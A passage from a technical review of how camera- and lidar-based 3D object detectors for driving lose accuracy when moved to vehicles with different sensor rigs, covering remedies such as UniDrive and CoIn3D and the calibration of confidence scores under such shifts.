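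The CARLA experiment also shows a benefit of explicit projection. The researchers varied pitch and yaw by up to 20 degrees and height by up to 76 cm. Lift-Splat-Shoot (LSS), the design on which BEVDet and BEVDepth are based, lost much less accuracy than CVT when the camera was raised. Klinghoffer and colleagues attribute this to the way LSS sums features over each vertical column, which discards height. Changes in pitch and yaw reduced the accuracy of both networks.

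Their remedy is to synthesise training images from the new viewpoint. A network estimates the depth of each image, builds a surface from it and renders that surface from the new camera position. Training on a mix of these and the original images restored accuracy to the level of the unchanged camera. The paper's headline gain of 14.7 percentage points is measured against the first column of the table, while the average gain over keeping the old extrinsics is 4.5 points. The retrained scores are slightly inflated because each is the best of three versions with different shares of synthesised images. The method needs to know the target viewpoint in advance, and this test covered only one camera. For complete rigs in simulation, Embacher and colleagues used neural rendering to convert the training data to the new vehicle's cameras, and all the detectors they tested improved.

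BEVDepth shows the same weakness in a milder form. It uses the camera parameters in the projection and also has a module that feeds them to the depth network. With this module and ordinary training on nuScenes, it scored the 0.040 reported above. When Kuang and colleagues added training images from varied cameras, the detector with the module reached 0.190, while one without it stayed at 0.041. The gain required both camera parameters that varied in training and a network that could use them to distinguish the cameras.

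### Changing only the rig

*UniDrive* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the camera rig by driving the same routes in CARLA with eight rigs of four to eight cameras. The study used a camera-only version of BEVFusion, which builds its map as LSS does, and trained it on four of the rigs. Each cell below gives the mAP in per cent, first for direct transfer and then with the paper's proposed remedy, also called UniDrive. Bold marks tests on the training rig, and "a" and "b" are two placements of the same six cameras.

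| Tested on | Trained on 5×70° + 110° | Trained on 6×60° | Trained on 6×80° a | Trained on 6×80° b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×95° | 4.9 / 60.1 | 3.8 / 58.9 | 3.8 / 55.9 | 3.5 / 53.6 |
| 5×75° | 7.2 / 66.7 | 3.4 / 62.2 | 30.4 / 65.2 | 29.6 / 62.7 |
| 5×70° + 110° | **63.9 / 68.8** | 4.6 / 63.6 | 9.2 / 63.7 | 8.9 / 57.9 |
| 6×60° | 9.2 / 63.1 | **69.3 / 64.6** | 1.8 / 59.6 | 1.7 / 62.6 |
| 6×70° | 67.5 / 68.4 | 8.1 / 65.0 | 16.4 / 68.9 | 16.1 / 62.5 |
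| 6×80° a | 8.5 / 69.4 | 0.6 / 64.4 | **66.7 / 69.4** | 63.2 / 64.5 |
| 6×80° b | 6.9 / 65.8 | 0.4 / 65.7 | 63.3 / 66.2 | **69.1 / 63.1** |
| 8×50° | 0.5 / 58.9 | 17.3 / 63.8 | 0.4 / 61.2 | 0.2 / 58.4 |

Direct transfer works in only three of the 28 cases, all with matching or nearly matching fields of view. Moving the 80-degree cameras between placements lowers performance by 3 to 6 points. Replacing the rear 110-degree camera of the nuScenes-style rig with another 70-degree camera does not lower it.

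Most of the losses grow with the change in focal length. All the images are 1,600 pixels wide, so an 80-degree camera has a focal length of about 953 pixels and a 75-degree camera about 1,043. A detector trained at 80 degrees that relied on apparent size would underestimate depth by 9 per cent at 75 degrees, 17 per cent at 70, 31 per cent at 60 and 44 per cent at 50. The first detector trained on 80-degree cameras scored 30.4, 16.4, 1.8 and 0.4 on those rigs. But moving from the nuScenes-style rig to 5×75°, where the same reliance would overestimate depth by 10 per cent, left a score of only 7.2, perhaps because the number and directions of the cameras changed too.

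Camera height mattered less. When Li and colleagues trained the detector with cameras at 1.6 m and tested it at 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5 m, its performance dropped by somewhat more than 10 points.

Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) confirmed the fragility of these detectors with more designs in a later benchmark, *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*. They replayed identical CARLA scenes for 14 rigs on vehicles from a sports car to a heavy lorry. Six of the rigs are a base rig with eight 65-degree cameras and five variants that each change only rotation, position, field of view or camera count. Widening the field of view to 90 degrees made BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR fail almost completely. With images 1,280 pixels wide, this change cuts the focal length from about 1,005 to 640 pixels, so a detector relying on apparent size would place a car that is 30 m away at 47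 m.

Bader and colleagues also tried to predict the loss from the camera parameters alone. Their rig distance pairs each camera on one vehicle with its closest counterpart on the other and adds a penalty for a different number of cameras:

$$D(A,B)=\frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{(i,j)}\big(\lambda_t\lVert t_i-t_j\rVert+\lambda_r\,d_R(r_i,r_j)+\lambda_f|f_i-f_j|\big)+(1-\alpha)\frac{|N_A-N_B|}{\max(N_A,N_B)}$$

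Here $M$ is the number of pairs, $t$ a camera's position, $r$ its orientation, $d_R$ the angle between two orientations, $f$ the field of view and $N$ the number of cameras. The weights were fitted on the base family and then used to rank transfers between the other rigs. The rank correlation with the measured losses was 0.72 for BEVDet, 0.73 for BEVFusion and 0.80 for PETR, but only 0.10 for Fast-BEV.

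Bader and colleagues conclude that position matters most because its fitted weight was the largest, but the weights multiply quantities in different units, so their sizes aren't comparable. Removing one term at a time is more informative. The correlation for BEVDet and BEVFusion fell by about 0.4 without the field-of-view term and barely changed without the position term. PETR showed the reverse, with its correlation falling by 0.58 without the position term, which fits its design because its position codes depend directly on where the cameras sit. All these detectors were weak even on their own rigs, with average mAPs between 0.09 and 0.16, which makes the relative losses noisy.

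### Converting images to virtual cameras

UniDrive, which appeared earlier as a remedy for camera height, leaves the detector alone and converts the images. The detector trains and runs on the views of a fixed set of virtual cameras, and software produces these views from whichever cameras the vehicle has. For each virtual pixel, it does the following:

1. It follows the line of sight to where it would meet flat ground.
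2. If that point is closer than a chosen distance, it assumes that the pixel shows the road there. Otherwise it assumes a surface at the chosen distance, curved around the camera.
3. It projects the assumed point into the real cameras and copies the colour it finds. Where several cameras see the point, it blends their colours.

If a virtual camera is in the same place as a real one, the assumed distance doesn't matter, because turning or zooming a camera doesn't change which objects lie along a line of sight. The conversion can therefore correct a change of lens almost perfectly, apart from lost resolution and missing edges. Errors arise when the two cameras are in different places. For example, the virtual camera might be 1.6 m above the road and the real one 2.1 m. The virtual camera's line of sight through a point half a metre up the side of a car 20 m away would meet the road at 29 m.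 The method assumes the point is there, so it takes the colour of a spot about 16 cm too high on the car from the real camera's image. The distortion is larger for taller objects and larger offsets between the cameras.

To limit these errors, Li and colleagues search for the virtual rig that best suits a whole fleet. An evolutionary algorithm generates sets of virtual cameras and scores each set by how far the corners of labelled objects shift from their correct directions, giving distant objects more weight. The search takes the real rigs as input, so a vehicle whose rig was not among them may do worse than the table suggests.

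UniDrive raised the average mAP over the 28 transfers from 14 to 63, compared with 67 for the original detector on the rigs it was trained on. UniDrive's largest drop from its score on the training rig was 13.5 points, for a move from six 80-degree cameras to four 95-degree ones. The conversion also raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points on two of the training rigs and lowered it by 5 to 6 on the others.

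UniDrive recovers far less on real data. In a comparison by Kuang and colleagues of methods trained on nuScenes, it scored 0.264 on Lyft and 0.144 on Waymo, while another method that resizes, crops and warps the images scored 0.224 and 0.116. Kuang and colleagues attribute these results to distortion of the scene's geometry, which is plausible because Waymo's cameras sit about 60 cm higher than nuScenes's. Other differences between the datasets must also contribute, and no conversion of images could remove them.

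### Correcting depth inside the detector

Another approach keeps the original images and corrects the learned depth. *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces DG-BEV, which applies the virtual-depth idea from single-camera detection to BEVDepth. On half of the Waymo test data, this step alone raised mAP from 0.040 to 0.272.

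DG-BEV adds two further steps. The first simulates small changes in camera orientation. It projects the bottom corners and centre of each labelled box into the original and altered views, finds the 2D image transformation that best maps one set of points to the other, and applies it to the whole image. Because the points all lie near the road, the transformation fits the road better than anything standing on it. This step raised mAP to 0.297. The second step trains the features so that a classifier can't use them to predict an image's focal-length range, and it left mAP unchanged. When Wang and colleagues tried a related version that included unlabelled Waymo images, mAP fell to 0.054. They suspect that the classifier had learned irrelevant differences, such as the padding around images of a different shape.

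Later methods keep the virtual focal length and add consistency checks during training. PD-BEV requires image features and map features to be consistent. UDGA-BEV requires depth and colour to match where the views of neighbouring cameras overlap, which assumes the training rig has enough overlap. The table gives vehicle mAP with BEVDepth as the base detector. CoIn3D is Kuang and colleagues' method.

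| | nuScenes to Waymo | Waymo to nuScenes | nuScenes to Lyft | Lyft to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.112 | 0.102 |
| DG-BEV | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.287 | 0.268 |
| PD-BEV | – | – | 0.304 | 0.263 |
| UDGA-BEV | 0.349 | 0.326 | 0.324 | 0.281 |
| CoIn3D | 0.381 | 0.349 | 0.375 | 0.303 |
| Trained on the target dataset | 0.552 | 0.475 | 0.602 | 0.401 |

The final figure in the last row comes from Wang and colleagues. Kuang and colleagues give 0.475 there, but that is the score for five merged vehicle classes, and the transfer from Lyft covers only cars.

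CoIn3D reaches 62 to 76 per cent of the accuracy of a detector trained on the target, compared with 7 to 25 per cent for direct transfer. From nuScenes to Waymo, rescaling depth by the focal length alone provides about two thirds of the total gain. From Waymo to nuScenes, CoIn3D and UDGA-BEV have nearly equal NDS\* (0.481 and 0.477) because CoIn3D's boxes have slightly larger position and heading errors.

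### How CoIn3D describes the rig to the network

BEVFormer and PETR don't predict a depth for each pixel, so rescaling predicted depth helps them little. CoIn3D instead changes the image features, which all three designs have. It computes four maps from the camera parameters, each with one or more values for every position in the image.

The inverse focal map has the value $1/f^2$ everywhere, where $f$ is the focal length, and the network multiplies its image features by this map. Kuang and colleagues reason that doubling the focal length makes an object cover four times as many pixels, so its total activation also grows fourfold. But the individual features of a convolutional network may not need this correction. Since the map is constant across an image, it may instead work by encoding the focal length in the overall strength of the features.

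The ground depth map gives the distance at which each pixel's line of sight meets a flat road, allowing for the camera's height and tilt. The ground gradient map describes how quickly that distance changes from one image row to the next. For a level camera, the distance changes by about $z^2/(fh)$ metres per row, where $z$ is the distance, $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $h$ is the camera height. At 20 m, one row covers about 48 cm of road in the resized nuScenes images and 25 cm in Waymo's. The network receives a logarithm of the inverse gradient because the raw values vary too sharply.

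The last map holds Plücker coordinates, a standard description of a line in space. For a pixel $p$, a camera at position $t$ and its rotation $R$, they consist of a direction and a moment:

$$d=RK^{-1}p,\qquad m=t\times d$$

The direction gives the way a pixel's line of sight points, and the moment gives where that line passes relative to the vehicle's origin. Both use the vehicle's coordinate frame, so the network gets a common description of neighbouring views even if the number of cameras changes.

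A single convolution combines the two ground maps and the Plücker map, and the network adds the result to the features. The network also receives all four maps unaltered as extra channels. These channels alone are not enough for it to use the maps well. In a shorter training run, they gave 0.247 mAP, compared with 0.320 for the full arrangement.

### Training views from cameras that never existed

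A network trained on one rig would receive nearly the same maps in every scene. CoIn3D therefore renders training images for random imaginary rigs. It combines the lidar scans of a drive into surfaces, using tracked labels to keep moving objects separate. It then calculates the depth of each camera pixel from those surfaces and turns the pixels into a cloud of small coloured blobs called Gaussians. Ordinary Gaussian splatting optimises the blobs for every scene, but CoIn3D gives them preset sizes and full opacity, so it needs no optimisation and renders about 450 images a second.

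Half of the training samples use these renderings. The virtual cameras have 0.7 to 1.4 times the original focal length, sit at heights of 1.5 to 2.2 m, and point up to 20 degrees to either side of the original direction. The other half of the samples are real images, resized to vary their focal length.

The table shows how the parts contribute from nuScenes to Waymo. None of these versions includes BEVDepth's own camera module.

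| Training views | Maps given to the network | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | All four | 0.215 |
| Resized real images | All four | 0.314 |
| Resized and rendered | None | 0.041 |
| Resized and rendered | Inverse focal | 0.332 |
| Resized and rendered | Inverse focal, ground depth | 0.365 |
| Resized and rendered | Inverse focal, ground depth, ground gradient | 0.375 |
| Resized and rendered | All four | 0.381 |

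With varied training views, the inverse focal map alone raises mAP from 0.041 to 0.332, about 86 per cent of the total gain. Focal length is again the largest obstacle. The Plücker map, the only one of the four that records the full position of each camera, adds less than one point of mAP.

Waymo's rig is also somewhat familiar to this detector because it falls within the range of the imaginary rigs, though its camera directions only just do. After resizing, its focal length is 1.37 times that of nuScenes, and its cameras sit at 2.1 m. The result therefore provides little evidence about performance on a lorry with cameras at 3 m. The method also requires lidar and tracked labels for the training vehicle's data, but the new vehicle needs neither.

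The flat-road assumption seems to do less harm. On the six Waymo sequences with the largest changes in elevation, the transferred detector scored 0.516 and a detector trained on Waymo scored 0.638. Both scored higher there than on the full test set, which suggests these scenes were easy in other respects.

CoIn3D also helped the other two designs, BEVFormer and PETR. From nuScenes to Lyft, it raised BEVFormer's score from 0.149 to 0.237 and PETR's from 0.013 to 0.332, while PD-BEV reached 0.208 and 0.032. From nuScenes to Waymo, it raised BEVFormer's score from 0.054 to 0.249 and PETR's from 0.048 to 0.200. Kuang and colleagues don't report results for either design trained on the target dataset, so the remaining loss is unknown. PETR's average position error on Waymo was still 1.14 m.

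### How much of the remaining loss comes from the rig

On the nuScenes scenes that Kuang and colleagues re-rendered for Waymo's cameras, CoIn3D raised mAP from 0.126 to 0.401. A detector trained for that rig reached 0.436, so CoIn3D achieved 92 per cent of the attainable accuracy, compared with 69 per cent on the real Waymo data. Most of its remaining loss on the real data may therefore come from differences other than the rig. However, the test favours CoIn3D because the same software rendered its training views and the test images, which may share flaws.

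Training on labelled data from several rigs doesn't remove the problem by itself. When Kuang and colleagues trained BEVDepth on nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft together, with three object classes, mAP on nuScenes rose only from 0.255 to 0.267. Adding CoIn3D raised it to 0.358, and also raised mAP on Lyft from 0.312 to 0.455 and on Waymo from 0.306 to 0.381. Some of this improvement reflects better training in general, since CoIn3D also improved a detector trained and tested on nuScenes alone, from 0.475 to 0.529. However, it slightly lowered the equivalent score on Waymo, from 0.552 to 0.538.

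Bader and colleagues trained BEVFusion on a mixture of data from six rigs, keeping the total amount the same as for a single rig. On three unseen rigs, it scored 38, 71 and 48 per cent below detectors trained for those rigs. Training on the mixture improved average transfer but didn't beat training on the best single rig. Keeping the amount of data fixed isolates the effect of rig variety, but a manufacturer with six vehicle types would normally have more data.

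Evidence from real vehicles with different rigs on the same roads is still missing. A doctoral thesis by Pineiro Monteagudo reports varied camera mountings in data from Verizon Connect, a fleet-management company, but studies their effect with a synthetic dataset. The two fleets in the Lyft data could provide a modest test on real vehicles. At an image width of 704 pixels, their cameras have focal lengths of about 506 and 403 pixels. A detector that was trained on the first fleet and relies on apparent size would therefore place a car 30 m from a vehicle in the second fleet at about 38 m. Kuang and colleagues list both rigs but report a single score for the whole dataset. Training on one fleet and testing on the other would show the effect of the cameras while the city and the labelling rules stay the same.

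## What a confidence score claims and how the claim is tested

A detector that loses accuracy on a new vehicle is less dangerous if its confidence scores fall too, because the planning software can then give its boxes less weight. Average precision (AP) can't show whether the scores have fallen, since it uses them only to rank the boxes.

Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, define confidence calibration as a match between score and precision at every score. For a box with score $s$, this means

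$$P(\text{correct}\mid s=p)=p\quad\text{for all } p$$

The definition requires a rule for which boxes count as correct. The box from the first section that sits 80 cm too far forward is correct under a 2 m distance threshold but wrong at an IoU of 0.7. The same scores can therefore be calibrated under the distance rule and too high under the IoU rule.

### Calibration, ranking and accuracy

Suppose a detector reports ten boxes on its training vehicle, five with a score of 0.8 and five with a score of 0.4. Four of the 0.8 boxes and two of the 0.4 boxes are correct, so precision equals the score in both groups. On a new vehicle, the detector again reports five boxes at each score, but only two of the 0.8 boxes and one of the 0.4 boxes are correct.

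The usual measure of the mismatch is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which Küppers and colleagues introduced. It sorts $N$ boxes into groups with similar scores and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its precision:

$$\text{D-ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar s_b-\text{precision}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of boxes in group $b$ and $\bar s_b$ is their mean score. On the new vehicle, D-ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.4| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.2|, or 0.3. Many papers multiply it by 100. The table shows the effect of halving every score.

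| D-ECE | Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 | Scores of 0.4 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training vehicle (4 and 2 correct) | 0 | 0.3, scores too low |
| New vehicle (2 and 1 correct) | 0.3, scores too high | 0 |

AP is the same in both columns. The halved scores are perfectly calibrated on the new vehicle, but halving them doesn't make the detector any more accurate. AP can therefore fall whether the scores stayed high or dropped by exactly the right amount.

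Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. If all ten boxes on the new vehicle had a score of 0.3, D-ECE would be zero because three of the ten are correct, but the scores would no longer help separate the correct boxes from the wrong ones.

### What a single D-ECE figure hides

D-ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a detector is overconfident or underconfident. In the table, 0.3 appears once for each case. In a reliability diagram, which plots each group's precision against its mean score, overconfident groups lie below the diagonal and underconfident groups lie above it. One detector can have both faults at different scores. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) found in *Can We Trust You?* that a lidar detector trained on KITTI was overconfident at scores below 0.7 and underconfident above.

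Errors can also cancel within a group. If half the boxes scored 0.7 are nearby cars, all correct, and half are distant cars, of which 40 per cent are correct, the group's precision is 0.7 and its gap is zero. Küppers and colleagues similarly found that a 2D detector's calibration error grew towards the edges of the image. With a new camera lens, depth errors grow with distance, so it makes sense to compute D-ECE separately for each distance band.

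Many low-scoring boxes make the average look better than it should. Adding 90 wrong boxes with a score of 0.01 to the ten on the new vehicle would cut D-ECE from 0.3 to 0.039. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) added dummy boxes with a score of zero to a detector's output, which lowered a related calibration error without changing AP.

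Researchers therefore discard boxes below a threshold, often 0.3, but the choice affects the result. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues compared several methods for improving calibration. *Cal-DETR* (2023) came first at a threshold of 0.3, but a simple rescaling of the scores did better at every other threshold they tried. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), which includes a calibration benchmark built on nuScenes, averages over 12 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60. A fixed threshold is especially awkward after a configuration shift. If the scores on the new vehicle halve, a threshold of 0.3 removes five of the ten boxes, and D-ECE is then computed on a different set than before.

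### Measures that include position

D-ECE treats every correct box alike, however well or badly placed. The localisation-aware version, LaECE, which Oksuz and colleagues introduced, compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes:

$$\text{LaECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar s_b-\text{precision}_b\times\overline{IoU}_b\big|$$

They compute this for each class and average the results, so that common classes don't dominate. If four of five boxes scored 0.8 are correct, and those four have an average IoU of 0.75, the target is 0.6 and the scores are 0.2 too high. Beemelmanns and colleagues replace IoU with $1-d/2$, where $d$ is the distance in metres between the predicted and true centres. A box 1 m out of place then counts as half correct. LaECE can therefore reflect a moderate depth error when D-ECE does not.

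A score that satisfies LaECE is no longer the probability that the box is correct, and improving either D-ECE or LaECE can worsen the other. When Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted a 2D detector's scores to minimise D-ECE, D-ECE fell from 12.8 to 0.9 per cent, but LaECE rose from 13.2 to 16.3 per cent.

Some detectors also predict a variance for each box parameter, such as the distance to the box's centre. If these variances are calibrated, the 90 per cent interval around each prediction contains the true value 90 per cent of the time. With $\hat\pi(p)$ as the share of true values inside the interval of nominal coverage $p$, the miscalibration area is

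$$\text{MCA}=\int_0^1|\hat\pi(p)-p|\,dp$$

The miscalibration area ranges from 0 to 0.5. If a detector reports a standard deviation of 0.5 m but its errors actually have a standard deviation of 1 m, its 68 per cent interval contains only 38 per cent of the true positions, and the miscalibration area is about 0.20.

Beemelmanns and colleagues calculate the area only from boxes that match a real object. A car placed 8 m too near would be left out, so the area can look reasonable on a new camera rig because it excludes the worst errors. Like D-ECE, the area has no sign.

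### Low scores, high scores and missing boxes

A detector on unfamiliar sensors can put a box in the wrong place with a low or high score, or report no box. Other software can discount a low-scoring box or wait for the next frame to confirm it. A wrong box with a high score is harder to catch because the planner will probably act on it. If the detector reports no box, the planner has no score to use.

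One mistake can produce two of these failures. If a detector places a car 22 m away when it is at 30 m, the benchmark counts a wrong box at 22 m and a missed car at 30 m. Score thresholds can also cause missing boxes. A planner that ignores boxes scored below 0.3 won't use one scored 0.2, so when scores fall on a new vehicle, even for good reason, doubtful boxes can drop below the threshold and be lost.

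Calibration measures count only the boxes a detector reports. Küppers and colleagues explain that a missed object has no score to compare with an outcome. A detector that finds two of ten cars and gives both a score close to 1 has a D-ECE close to zero. In a less extreme case, Kuzucu and colleagues report that a leading 2D detector still missed 22.7 per cent of objects after they had corrected its scores.

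Adjusting the scores can't recover objects the detector never proposed. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) make the same point about retraining only a detector's final stage in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detection under changed conditions. The final stage can't detect an object in a region that the earlier stages never proposed. A test of confidence on a new vehicle should therefore report recall alongside D-ECE, at the threshold the vehicle will use.

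### Would scores stay high after a camera change?

There is a simple argument that they would:

1. The class score depends on what an object looks like in the image.
2. A car still looks like a car through a new lens or from a new mounting position.
3. The change mainly corrupts the depth, which the network estimates separately and which doesn't affect the class score.

If all three premises hold, the detector will report misplaced boxes with high scores. This prediction is based on how detectors work, and the premises hold better for some designs than for others.

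The first premise is most plausible for a monocular detector such as FCOS3D, which outputs depth separately. But Oksuz and colleagues note that many recent 2D detectors combine the class score with an estimate of how well the box fits. A 3D detector could similarly lower the score of a box whose depth is uncertain.

That would help only if the network's predicted uncertainty rose on the new camera, and a change in focal length alone is unlikely to raise it. With the camera height unchanged, a car 30 m away seen through Waymo's longer lens would have the same size and image row as an ordinary car at 22 m in nuScenes. A network trained on nuScenes would therefore predict as low a depth error for it as for any other car at 22 m.

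Changing a camera's height, unlike changing its lens, makes an object's apparent size and its point of contact with the road imply different depths. A network could in principle learn to lower its scores when the two depths differ, but training on a single camera height would not teach it to. Scores should therefore fall more after a change of height than after a change of lens, if they fall at all.

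Deshmukh and colleagues support the second premise in general terms. They argue that confusing style or meaning harms classification, while changes in object scale harm box estimates, so a detector can still recognise objects that it misplaces. The premise has limits, because a new camera setup may also make objects look unfamiliar. A lens may make a nearby car larger than any in the training data, and a camera on a lorry looks down on roofs. Oksuz and colleagues suggest that detectors tend not to become wildly overconfident on unfamiliar input, because training includes up to about a thousand times as many background regions as objects. This imbalance would lower scores for a car that looks strange, but not for one that looks normal and only seems closer.

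The third premise is doubtful for bird's-eye-view (BEV) detectors. In BEVDet and BEVDepth, the detection head scores features on the ground map after the network has used its depth estimates to place them there. If the new images make the network spread its depth scores over many candidate depths, a car's features smear along the line of sight. This weakens the peak on the map, which should lower the confidence score.

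But a depth estimate can be wrong without being spread out. If the depth scores peak sharply at 22 m, the car's features form a compact group there. The head applies the same weights across the whole map, so it could score that group almost as highly as a correctly placed one. The group would be narrower than normal, which may lower the score somewhat, because a car 1.8 m wide at 30 m spans only 1.3 m when projected to 22 m. So the argument for high scores is fairly strong for monocular detectors but uncertain for BEV detectors, where the outcome depends on how sharply the depth scores peak.

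### Would scores fall with a sparser lidar?

A lidar with fewer beams still measures distance correctly, so its detector receives fewer points from each object, but those points are still in the right places. The example car 30 m away would return about 23 points to nuScenes' lidar, as many as a car nearly 70 m away would return to KITTI's.

Distant cars return few lidar points and are harder to detect, so a network trained on KITTI should have learned to give lower scores to objects with few points. In the training data, a cluster of 23 points at 30 m would also more often be a bush or a mostly hidden car than a car in full view, so the network might treat it as background. A sparser lidar should therefore lead mainly to low scores and missing boxes, though this is also only a prediction.

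There are also reasons to expect some overconfidence. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger got imprecise boxes from voxel detectors on other lidars. If those boxes keep high scores, such a detector could be well calibrated under a 2 m distance rule but badly overconfident at an IoU of 0.7. A change of mounting height could have a similar effect, because a car seen from a slightly higher lidar may keep most of its shape while the network places its box too high.

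### Correcting the scores

If scores are consistently too high or too low, a developer can adjust them without retraining the detector. The standard methods learn a correction from labelled boxes that the detector did not train on. Two of them work on the logit of the score, $\ell=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which is zero at a score of 0.5. With $\sigma$ as the function that turns a logit back into a score, they are

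$$s'_{\text{temperature}}=\sigma(\ell/T),\qquad s'_{\text{Platt}}=\sigma(a\ell+b)$$

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, $T$. Values above 1 pull all scores towards 0.5, and values below 1 push them away from it. Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, so it couldn't lower the new vehicle's 0.8 to the correct 0.4. Platt scaling adds a shift and can make this correction. With $a$ at about 0.55 and $b$ at about −1.16, it maps 0.8 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.2.

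Isotonic regression fits the observed outcomes with a curve, usually stepped, that never falls as the score rises. It is more flexible than methods that assume a particular formula for the curve, but it needs more labelled boxes to avoid fitting chance variations.

All three preserve the order of the scores, apart from ties that isotonic regression can create, so AP hardly changes. In the comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues, Platt scaling lowered D-ECE from 12.8 to 0.9 and isotonic regression lowered it to 1.3, while AP stayed at 44.1. Cal-DETR, which builds calibration into training, had a higher D-ECE, 8.7.

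Feng and colleagues applied similar corrections to predicted variances. Dividing each variance by a constant keeps the error distribution Gaussian, which many object trackers require, but isotonic regression does not. Neither method moves the predicted box, so if a new lens makes every car seem 8 m too near, the correction can only widen the intervals until they include the true position.

A correction fitted on the old sensors works on the new ones only if a given score still means the same thing:

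$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{correct}\mid s)=P_{\text{old}}(\text{correct}\mid s)$$

In the ten-box example, the scores on the training vehicle were already right, so a correction fitted there would change nothing and D-ECE on the new vehicle would stay at 0.3. If a sparser lidar lowers scores in step with precision, the equation roughly holds and the old correction may carry over, but the equation fails if a new lens leaves scores high while the boxes move. Beemelmanns and colleagues object more generally that these methods apply the same correction to every input, even inputs unlike the data used to fit them.

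An unsuitable correction can be worse than none. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on images from a different dataset, D-ECE rose from 12.8 to 14.2 instead of falling to 1.3. But when they fitted it on clear street images and tested it in fog, a variant of LaECE still fell from 18.5 to 10.0. Feng and colleagues also report that their corrections for a lidar detector generalised well between datasets. The fog result is weak evidence about a new lens, because fog mostly affects how visible objects are, while a new lens can leave them clearly visible but in the wrong place.

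Refitting the correction on labelled data from the new vehicle is safer. Platt scaling has only two parameters, so it needs relatively little data. Estimating precision at one score level with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 boxes. But after a transfer as poor as BEVDepth's from nuScenes to Waymo, the corrected scores of most boxes would probably be close to zero, and any sensible threshold would remove them.

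## Measured confidence of detectors under changed sensors

Most studies of confidence under difficult conditions change the weather or the lighting, but at least one also removes beams from lidar scans. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns and colleagues compared a lidar detector's scores with its precision on normal nuScenes data and on altered scans. Its detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) was 15.5 per cent on normal data and 22.5 per cent on the altered scans. The second figure is an average that includes snow, fog and motion blur, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a changed sensor.

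### Lidar scans with fewer beams, fewer points or a wrong position

The study covers two detectors. The first is PETR, the multi-camera detector described earlier. The second is a version of PETR in which Beemelmanns and colleagues replaced the image encoder with the point-cloud encoder from SECOND and kept the rest of the network. This second detector is different from the anchor-based SECOND detector in the beam-count experiments, although they share an encoder. Both detectors in the study refine 900 candidate objects, called queries, and turn each into a class score, a box and a variance for each box parameter.

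Both trained on normal nuScenes data. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted corrections to the scores on 40 per cent of the validation data and tested on the remaining 60 per cent. They matched boxes to objects by the distance between centres and averaged the errors over the ten nuScenes classes.

The altered data come from *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark by the same research group. It applies ten kinds of damage to nuScenes recordings, each at three levels of severity. Three of the ten kinds resemble a change to the lidar or its mounting.

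| Alteration | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beams kept, out of 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Points removed at random | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Misalignment of lidar and cameras | 1° in 20% of the data | 2° in 40% | 3° in 60% |

Beam removal imitates a sparser lidar with the same field of view. The mild level imitates the most realistic replacement sensor, but *Query2Uncertainty* gives only the average over all three levels. Misalignment is closer to a wrongly measured mounting angle than to a configuration shift. The lidar detector doesn't use the cameras, so this test can affect it only by moving the scan out of line with the labels. The scan's density and pattern stay the same.

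### How far corrections fitted on normal data still work

The table gives D-ECE in per cent. The "altered" columns are averages over six alterations for the lidar detector and five for PETR.

| Correction | Lidar, normal | Lidar, altered | PETR, normal | PETR, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 22.5 | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| Platt scaling, one for all classes | 10.1 | 15.8 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| Platt scaling, one per class | 2.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
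| Isotonic regression, one per class | 1.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 |

Fitting a separate correction for each class reduces the error most. The corrections are less effective on altered data, where the lidar detector's error with class-wise Platt scaling rises from 2.3 to 7.0, but this is still less than a third of the uncorrected error. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that corrected detectors have about the same error as uncorrected ones on altered data. Their figures support this for PETR with a single correction (12.1 corrected, 13.0 uncorrected), but not for corrections fitted to each class.

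The next table shows which alterations matter most for the lidar detector with class-wise Platt scaling. It includes LaECE, the version of the error that also accounts for a box's position.

| Test data | D-ECE (%) | LaECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| Points removed | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Motion blur | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| Fog | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Snow | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Beams removed | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| Misalignment | 10.8 | 20.2 |

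Removing beams disturbed the scores more than snow or fog did. It also caused nearly twice the error of removing random points, although it leaves more of the scan. If all beams carry equal numbers of points, the three beam levels keep 29 per cent of the points on average, compared with 20 per cent for random removal. In the thinned KITTI scans, removing whole lines likewise reduced accuracy more than removing points along each line.

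*Query2Uncertainty* gives no accuracy or recall for the altered scans, so its results don't show how many objects the detector missed. Results in *MultiCorrupt* suggest it missed many. There, five detectors that combine lidar and cameras kept 63 to 79 per cent of their nuScenes detection score with beams removed, 85 to 93 per cent with points removed and 69 to 81 per cent under misalignment. A detector with only a lidar can't fall back on cameras, so it would probably lose more. TransFusion, which takes its initial candidate objects from the lidar alone, did worst of the five with beams removed.

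### Whether the scores were too high or too low

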